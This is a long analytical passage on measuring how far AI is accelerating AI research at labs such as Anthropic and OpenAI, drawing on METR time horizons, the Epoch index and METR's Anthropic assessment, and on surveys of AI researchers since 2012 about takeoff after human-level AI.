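Anthropic rates its research and development work on a six-step scale, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). The best-known figure is the share of work at AL4, "AI leads", where an AI agent completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the results. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development work is at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds must be at AL3.

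Other counts are simpler but less informative. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. That share can't rise much further, however research changes. OpenAI's research organisation reports 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But an agent's workday may be worth much more or much less than a person's, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that counts like these can reward quantity over quality.

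OpenAI also tests its models on problems from its own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. So a laboratory can use several days of agent work for each day of human work and still depend on people for some tasks.

The share of work that AI leads also doesn't show which work it leads. People still set the overall direction at the laboratories and decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful thing a person did was choose the direction. Sceptics can point out that a person was still needed for that choice, while those who expect a fast takeoff can point out that little else was left for people to do.

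If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole process becomes 1/(1−*s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that AI does instantly | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If Anthropic's 26% refers to a share of researchers' time, having AI lead that work can make the company's research at most about a third faster. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks on which AI only assists. But Amdahl's law also implies that automating a little more work raises the maximum speed-up more when most of the work is already automated. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum, just as going from nothing to 50% does. Pistillo and colleagues use this to argue that companies will lose more and more potential speed by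 keeping the remaining tasks human, so competition will lead them to hand those over to AI too.

The law already applies at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic also reports that Claude's working sessions are idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person. This could mean that people are still the bottleneck, or that each session could run five times as fast without them, but neither is quite right if researchers keep many sessions open and deliberately leave most of them waiting.

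A rising level of automation doesn't show that progress is accelerating. If a laboratory automates half its work and then automates nothing more, it becomes up to twice as fast and stays at that pace. A laboratory could even automate more every year without speeding up, if the extra automation only made up for ideas getting harder to find.

### How much faster people work

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them, so asking researchers is an unreliable way to measure it. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

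The tools have improved a great deal since then, but such trials have become harder to run. METR (2026) found that its follow-up study was missing many of the tasks on which AI would help most, and probably the most active AI users. This was mainly because developers now expected more from AI, though METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR therefore regards its newer estimate as a likely lower bound.

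Small internal surveys also have problems. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a no. The 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these informal polls very little weight.

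Even an accurate figure of this kind would not measure progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would have to mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that point.

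Experiments still need chips, so faster staff don't speed up progress in proportion. If λ is 0.6 in the growth equation, and labour and a fixed stock of computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, then multiplying labour by four doubles research input and makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Multiplying labour by 12 makes it about 2.1 times as fast. A large reported gain in productivity is therefore compatible with only a doubling of the rate of progress, although other plausible values would give a different answer.

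Some researchers try to infer how much AI speeds up a company's work from the amount of code it produces. Thomas Kwa has done this for Anthropic, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. The inference is difficult because people choose to write different code when coding takes less effort. If coding originally took half of everyone's time and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output of code. A larger rise would mean that the other work had also become faster, or that people were writing code they previously wouldn't have thought worth the effort.

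### Time horizons

METR's time horizons are not based on self-reports. METR gives a model software tasks, measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The headline figure is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%, and METR also publishes the length for 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be very far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so these two points determine the rest of it. The model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes, and 95% of the time on tasks of about two minutes. The length of the tasks Opus 4.5 could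 usefully do therefore ranges from minutes to hours, depending on how often the user can tolerate a failure. In research, that tolerance depends on how easily someone can check the result, because a model that fails half the time is still very useful if a test catches the failures.

The horizon originally seemed to double about every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. METR's January 2026 update put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Pistillo and colleagues put it at about four months. A constant doubling time is already exponential growth, so a shorter one means the growth rate itself has risen. This acceleration began in 2024, however, when AI was doing very little AI research.

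Horizons have become hard to measure because METR is running out of tasks that the best models fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, that length is near or beyond the longest task METR has, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5 was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. The range for its successor, Opus 4.6, was even wider.

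METR's January update included 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But longer tasks are expensive to create and check, and models may improve faster than METR can write them. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, chosen because success is clear and an agent can check its own work. Much of research isn't like that, so a horizon of a week on METR's tasks wouldn't mean that a model could do a week of a researcher's job.

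### The capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes it, finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, with growth speeding up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in time horizons sped up less, by 40%, in October 2024.

Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. In another analysis, Epoch AI compared four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves fitted any one of these three almost as well. The fourth measure, based on a test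 called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

The 2024 acceleration makes faster progress a less reliable sign that AI has begun to improve itself. Progress sped up then because people found a better way to train models. The acceleration was nearly as large as the one METR later found at Anthropic, but as late as January 2025, AI was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. Progress could speed up again for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research.

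Claude Mythos Preview was a large advance on earlier models in the spring of 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd argued that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump. In an internal Anthropic survey, one of 18 researchers thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist.

The index is also too imprecise to show small changes of pace. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling software efficiency adds 4.5 points, so this range of almost seven points is equivalent to about one and a half doublings. A trend across many models is more reliable than any one score, but it takes time for enough new models to come out after a suspected change.

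### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the loop so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about autonomous research.

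METR's main calculation uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and was 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. According to Infobae, the pace between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison.

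METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's published figures because it includes models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times with Haiku 5.5, so its published figures were below a doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders who saw no acceleration may therefore have read the public data correctly but been wrong about the pace at Anthropic.

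METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help, which would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

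Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant rather than alone, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. The staff's account fits Amdahl's law, under which the 26% of work that AI leads can explain a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. Most of a doubling therefore has to come from the much larger share of work that people and AI do together.

METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. People who expect a fast takeoff have good reason to consider this the most important finding, because compute bottlenecks are among the main reasons to doubt the software loop. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it saw more data, and isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so other researchers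 can't check it or use it to improve their models.

The redactions affect the whole report, which originally ran to about 100 pages. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed has several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He has promised that Anthropic will do its own analysis.

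People with access to internal data still disagree about how much AI has accelerated progress. Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities refers to "dramatically accelerated" progress attributable to AI. In a filing for its stock-market listing in early November, the company said it might soon meet this definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has, based on her colleagues' report. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

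METR's comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 can't show whether the pace is still rising. Suppose progress had been one unit a year and is now two. It might stay at two, as it would after a single improvement in methods, or rise to three and then five as AI takes over more of the work. The data so far could look much the same either way. A second acceleration that followed a further rise in automation and had no other obvious cause would be much better evidence of a feedback loop.

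### Naam's reading and Patel's

The technologist Ramez Naam is sceptical of figures like these, arguing that the research tasks AI has automated are short and that progress is not accelerating. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, thinks AI may become good at AI research as suddenly as it became good at mathematics.

Naam's point about short tasks was clearly right a year ago, when a model could reliably do only 27 minutes of work and needed a person to divide up a project and combine the results. It is less true now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, whereas in 2023 the tasks were ones that take experts seconds. But a day-long task is still a small part of a months-long research project, and GPT-6's failures at debugging show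 that AI can't yet do every task of that length.

His claim that progress isn't accelerating holds up less well. It is defensible if one looks only at released models and starts after the 2024 acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors take an explosion seriously, also describes progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. But METR's data now suggest that progress is accelerating in at least one laboratory. Someone who agrees with Naam can still cite the estimates of 1.1 and 1.4, but would have to explain why they are better than the central estimate.

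Some evidence also points to the kind of sudden change Patel has in mind. Anthropic's index rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months. In September 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to produce what Pistillo and colleagues describe as a machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. AI research shares some of the features that made rapid AI progress possible in mathematics. The work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and agents can often test a change and see at once whether it helped.

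Patel's comparison doesn't hold where research depends on large experiments. A computer can check a formal proof without building anything, so 10,000 agents can try 10,000 approaches, but they can't all train models on the same chips at once. The largest training runs can take three months or more. The comparison is a good one when small experiments predict the results of large ones. Otherwise, AI could become very good at designing experiments and still have to wait to run them.

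Mathematics also shows that AI can gain a skill suddenly without speeding up everything else. Models can solve hard problems, but mathematicians still have other work, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. In AI research, programming and small-scale testing may likewise be automated very quickly, while choosing research directions takes much longer to automate. Patel would then be right about most of the tasks, but Naam's view of the pace would hold for longer than one would expect.

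So far, the evidence supports Naam on what AI can do without people but contradicts him on whether progress has sped up. Patel's view is mainly about the future, so a year in which AI served mostly as an assistant doesn't refute it. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for neglecting the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates everything, and such a speed-up seems to be happening.

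### What faster progress leaves open

Even a lasting acceleration wouldn't show that superintelligence will follow. If Anthropic keeps progressing at twice its old rate, it will make ten years' worth of progress in five. Whether that is enough depends on how much progress superintelligence requires, which can't be inferred from speed alone. METR's estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, and the last obstacles may involve other kinds of tasks.

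Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable, and it describes several possible futures. Progress might stall because exponential curves turn out to be S-shaped or because chips and energy run short. AI might instead keep making companies more productive while people choose the direction, so that 100 employees could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over the whole process of AI development. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it is fairly close to its bend, so the absence of flattening is weak evidence about progress several years from now.

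Complete automation of AI research would not settle the question either, because an AI system that develops its successor without people won't necessarily make it much better. If each generation took three months to train and were only 1% more capable than the last, AI systems would be about 1.6 times as capable after twelve years.

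## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Nobody can yet measure how much better an AI would be than the AI that designed it, so survey organisers have asked AI researchers to estimate where this process would lead. Two sets of surveys ask respondents to suppose that human-level AI exists and estimate how likely something far better would be within two years and within thirty. Most other surveys cited in this debate don't ask what would happen after AGI.

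### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom ran the first of these surveys in 2012 and 2013 and published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided the term "artificial general intelligence" because they thought people associated it with particular groups and opinions. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within thirty years.

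On the scale of Morris and colleagues, HLMI in this sense is roughly level 2, while the system in the question is above level 5.

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups: attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek association for AI, and the hundred most-cited living authors in the field. The table gives each group's median answers. The last column is an estimate of when the chance would reach 50%, assuming the yearly chance stays constant between the second year and the thirtieth.

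| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even chance after about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% | 22 years |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% | 9 years |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% | 26 years |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% | 15 years |

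The overall figure of 75% is higher than the median of every group except the AGI conference participants, who supplied 42% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI. That is a fair summary of the AGI conference participants' views, but the most-cited authors thought it was about as likely as not.

The groups differed much less about when HLMI would arrive. The median year by which respondents gave it an even chance was 2040 at the AGI conferences, 2048 among the philosophers and theorists, and 2050 in the other two groups. The AGI conference attendees expected HLMI only ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did, but were far more confident about what would follow.

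Individual answers varied widely. For the 30-year question, the mean was 62% and the standard deviation was 35 percentage points. An even spread of answers from 0 to 100% would have given a standard deviation of only 29 points. At least half of the respondents gave 75% or more, so for the mean to be 62%, the lower half must have averaged less than 50%. For the two-year question, the mean was 19%, nearly twice the median, so the upper half must have averaged at least 28%. Most respondents thought a fast takeoff unlikely, but quite a few gave it a probability that people would take seriously in other contexts.

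### Ten per cent, three times running

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, put similar questions to much larger samples in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It contacted people who had recently published at two leading AI conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

These surveys define HLMI much more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns feasibility, not adoption, and excludes tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

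Respondents then answer three questions about what would happen next. One is about AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions, meaning either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. Another is about a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress worldwide. The third describes an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be "broadly correct", choosing one of five bands from "quite unlikely" to "quite likely".

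| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Intelligence-explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
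| Answers to each question above | 213–232 | 339–386 | 281–299 |
| Year with an even chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |

About one in ten of the 2023 participants answered each of these questions, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by randomly assigning most questions to only part of the sample. Random assignment keeps the smaller group representative of everyone who took part. But the median estimate of a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI comes from 281 answers, not from all 2,778 participants.

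Researchers' answers about what follows HLMI hardly changed in seven years, even though their expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone. Someone who came to believe in the software loop during that time should have revised both answers. The launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 seems to have led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner without changing what they expected from it. But the medians may hide some movement, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. A fair number of them could move from 5% to 10%, or from 10% to 15%, without changing a median of 10%.

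In all three surveys, respondents thought explosive technological progress was more likely than AI vastly better than humans. Such progress could happen without vastly better AI if there were more AI systems but no smarter ones, which Ord calls a labour explosion. It is also hard to be vastly better than humans at some professions. For example, a machine can't drive a lorry vastly more safely than a careful driver who has never had an accident, though it might drive one vastly more cheaply.

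The low two-year figure is still odd. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi objects that it conflicts with the definition of HLMI, under which machines already do every task better and more cheaply than people, including AI research. HLMI would therefore arrive well after the point at which Good and Chalmers expected machines to start designing better machines. Price alone should also have raised the answers, because HLMI would be at least 16 times cheaper after two years if computing costs fell as fast as the DeepMind report estimates.

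A respondent could defend 10% by arguing that experiments and chip factories would slow the machines down, or that 16 times cheaper isn't "vastly" cheaper. But these surveys start from a far higher level of AI than Müller and Bostrom's did, and the two-year median is the same, at 10%. The most likely explanation is that many respondents had a vaguer idea of human-level AI in mind. If so, their answers are closer to forecasts about the step from AGI to ASI than the official definition suggests, but nobody knows what kind of AGI they were imagining.

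Another question in the 2023 survey is relevant to the software loop. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of any one of five inputs. On average, they thought halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. People who believe this should expect relatively little from a huge increase in AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips. The differences between the inputs were small, though, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

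AI Impacts conducted a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The even-chance date for HLMI became another five years earlier, moving to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Portfolio's account covers dates, risks and the preferred pace of development, but not the questions about what follows HLMI. The new date doesn't show whether answers to those questions changed, because they stayed the same in 2023 when the date shifted much more.

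### What the wording does to the date

The 2023 survey asked about full automation in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when this would be true of every *occupation*. Their combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

The dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and Portfolio reports that it was 56 years in the fourth survey, where the date for occupations was 2098. The gap is too large and too consistent to be an accident of one sample.

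Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions get different answers, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after questions about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents have named a job they expect to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation", or estimate when employers will replace people rather than when they could.

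People who quote these surveys usually give the earlier date. When Grace first reported the 2022 results, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), she acknowledged that her headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations.

A second effect comes from how the survey asks the question. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until each one. The other half received fixed numbers of years and gave the probability for each. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

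This effect matters for superintelligence because the surveys asked about the period after HLMI only in the form that produces later dates. Respondents were given "two years" and "thirty years" and filled in the chances. Their median answers in 2023 were 10% and 60%, which correspond to an even chance after about 22 years, using the same interpolation as in the table of Müller and Bostrom's groups. If the effect were as strong here as it is for HLMI, asking people to name the year would have cut the gap to about 11 years. That figure is too rough to rely on, but it shows how unreliable the 22-year estimate is. If two researchers gave these two estimates in a debate, they would seem to belong to rival schools of thought.

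The choice between tasks and occupations matters even more, because it moves the starting point by about three times the estimated gap between HLMI and superintelligence.

### Surveys that stop at AGI

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% said it was unlikely or very unlikely. The survey had no questions about superintelligence. The 76% would include anyone who expects a new approach to produce AGI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2036, as well as anyone who expects neither this century.

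In another survey of AI researchers, from 2025, 51% agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't cover ASI either. Some of the 24% may think AGI is likely but not inevitable, or expect governments to prevent it.

A small survey from October 2026 covered both superintelligence and self-improvement. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey defined AGI as AI that matches a well-trained person and ASI as AI that is considerably better than the best human experts, both across a wide range of intellectual work. Its definition of recursive self-improvement allowed for a little human involvement.

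| | AGI | Recursive self-improvement | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists already | 22.3% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 21.4% | – |
| In six to ten years | – | – | 20.6% |
| In more than 25 years | – | – | 12.7% |
| Never | 3.9% | 2.9% | – |

The dashes mark answers that Playtech doesn't report. With so few people, each figure could easily be off by several percentage points.

About 23 people said that AGI already exists and about six said that ASI does, so at least 17 believe that AGI has arrived but superintelligence has not. About 27 said that recursive self-improvement is already happening, and at least 20 of them don't think it has produced superintelligence. They may expect an intelligence explosion next year, or they may be thinking of something like Anthropic's present use of Claude and expect no explosion at all. The definition of recursive self-improvement allows both,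 since it doesn't specify how much better each version has to be.

Just over half (52.4%) said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, compared with the 76% in the AAAI survey who doubted scaling. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that researchers changed their minds over eighteen months of rapid progress. Another 26.2% said that current methods might be enough, and some of the AAAI respondents who chose "unlikely" would have agreed with that answer.

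### Who replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He told them that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided, and that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. If many other sceptics also refused, the survey would have missed the people most likely to answer 0%.

To check this, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people who hadn't replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. Two of the three were most-cited authors, and they expected HLMI earlier than the rest of their group, not later as one might fear. But Müller and Bostrom accept that three people are too few for a confident judgement. They also compared only the dates for HLMI, on which their four groups had roughly agreed.

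Of the hundred most-cited authors, 29 replied, and their median estimate of the probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 50%. Strictly, this shows only that at least 15 of the hundred put the chance at 50% or higher, since the views of the other 71 are unknown. The invitation included a notice that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*, which may have attracted some people and put others off.

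AI Impacts took more care to avoid a biased sample. It described the survey vaguely in its invitations so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to reply. In a 2023 pilot, many more people responded when offered $50, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone. Grace and colleagues then looked for signs that the respondents were unusual and found none that would change the results much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people who misunderstand the survey's method think it is less robust than it is.

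These checks are reassuring about characteristics that the organisers could observe. But among people of the same age, country and speciality, those who enjoy thinking about superintelligence may still have been more willing to respond. A $50 payment helps, since it attracts people who don't care about the subject. Even so, the response rate has fallen with every survey, to 10% in the fourth. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations that time, and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

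Portfolio reports that the organisers of the fourth survey think it probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. This gap may matter more than the previous one for the question of what follows AGI. Including more of these researchers would make the sample better informed, but not obviously less biased.

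A sample can also be selective on purpose. A 2026 survey covered 59 leaders in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing harm. Few people devote a career to that work unless they already take a rapid passage to superintelligence seriously. Their views are useful because many of them have thought about takeoff for longer than the average conference author has. But their views don't represent the opinion of AI researchers in general, and neither does the 90% that people at the AGI conferences gave in 2012.

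An older poll shows how much results can depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop at which AI got its name. The organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 50 said never and 50 said in more than fifty years. Six or seven years later, only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%. AI made some progress in between, but "every other aspect of human intelligence" is also much more demanding than "most human professions".

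### Whether AI researchers can forecast

Grace and colleagues concede that experts in a subject often forecast it badly, that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting, and that the framing effects are a bad sign. They add that answers to many questions varied so much that most respondents must be wrong. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* includes superforecasters as well as experts.

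In the 2023 survey, respondents gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI announced its machine-checked result on the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years later. If the result stands, AI needed about a ninth of the expected time. An even chance within 27 years leaves some room for an early success, and one case can't show that researchers are always too cautious. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents moved 21 earlier but 11 later.

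The same comparison raises doubts about the long-range forecasts. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, fourteen months apart, the forecasts for those 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for the automation of all occupations 48 years earlier. If researchers had derived the distant dates from their views on particular tasks, a one-year change in the task forecasts would hardly have produced a 48-year change in the forecast for all occupations. The distant dates seem instead to have followed the mood of the field, which had changed a good deal since ChatGPT's release.

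Some respondents also contradict themselves. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 18% answered that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50%.

Grace and colleagues reply that averages of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate, and that AI researchers know the technology and its history better than almost anyone. They want people to use the forecasts alongside other evidence, such as hardware trends and economic analysis. Averaging is reasonable for tasks like folding laundry, where researchers know the obstacles and some will guess too high and others too low. It helps much less when everyone's errors have the same cause. Nobody has experience of machines that do all of AI research, and respondents who misread the definition of HLMI in the same way will all be wrong in the same direction. The 10% figure is good evidence of how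 seriously researchers took a very fast takeoff in 2023, but weak evidence of how likely one is.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 results soon after they came out. Like most of the press coverage, it focused on the risk of human extinction. A survey can exaggerate that risk and still be right about takeoff, because the questions of whether superintelligence would be dangerous and whether it would arrive quickly are separate.

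### Two camps or one spread

If AI researchers are as divided as the public debate might suggest, surveys should find that most either expect an intelligence explosion or think the idea is nonsense, with few in between.

In 2016, when AI Impacts first asked about the intelligence-explosion argument, the answers were as follows.

| Is the argument broadly correct? | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
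| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The share of respondents in each group rises steadily from the believers to the sceptics, and the largest group is only about twice the size of the smallest. Any line dividing them into two camps would separate many people with similar views. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer was still in the middle band.

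The middle band may include people with no opinion, though, since someone who has never considered the question might choose the middle to be safe. They would give the same answer as someone who has thought hard about compute bottlenecks and concluded that the chances are even. If many of the 21% have no opinion, researchers with a settled view could be more divided than they appear in the table.

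Answers to other questions suggest that most individuals are unsure, too. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome from HLMI. AI Impacts notes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists. Grace and colleagues also asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". These questions concern outcomes and dates rather than takeoff, but if researchers were split into two hostile camps, they would probably have given different answers from these.

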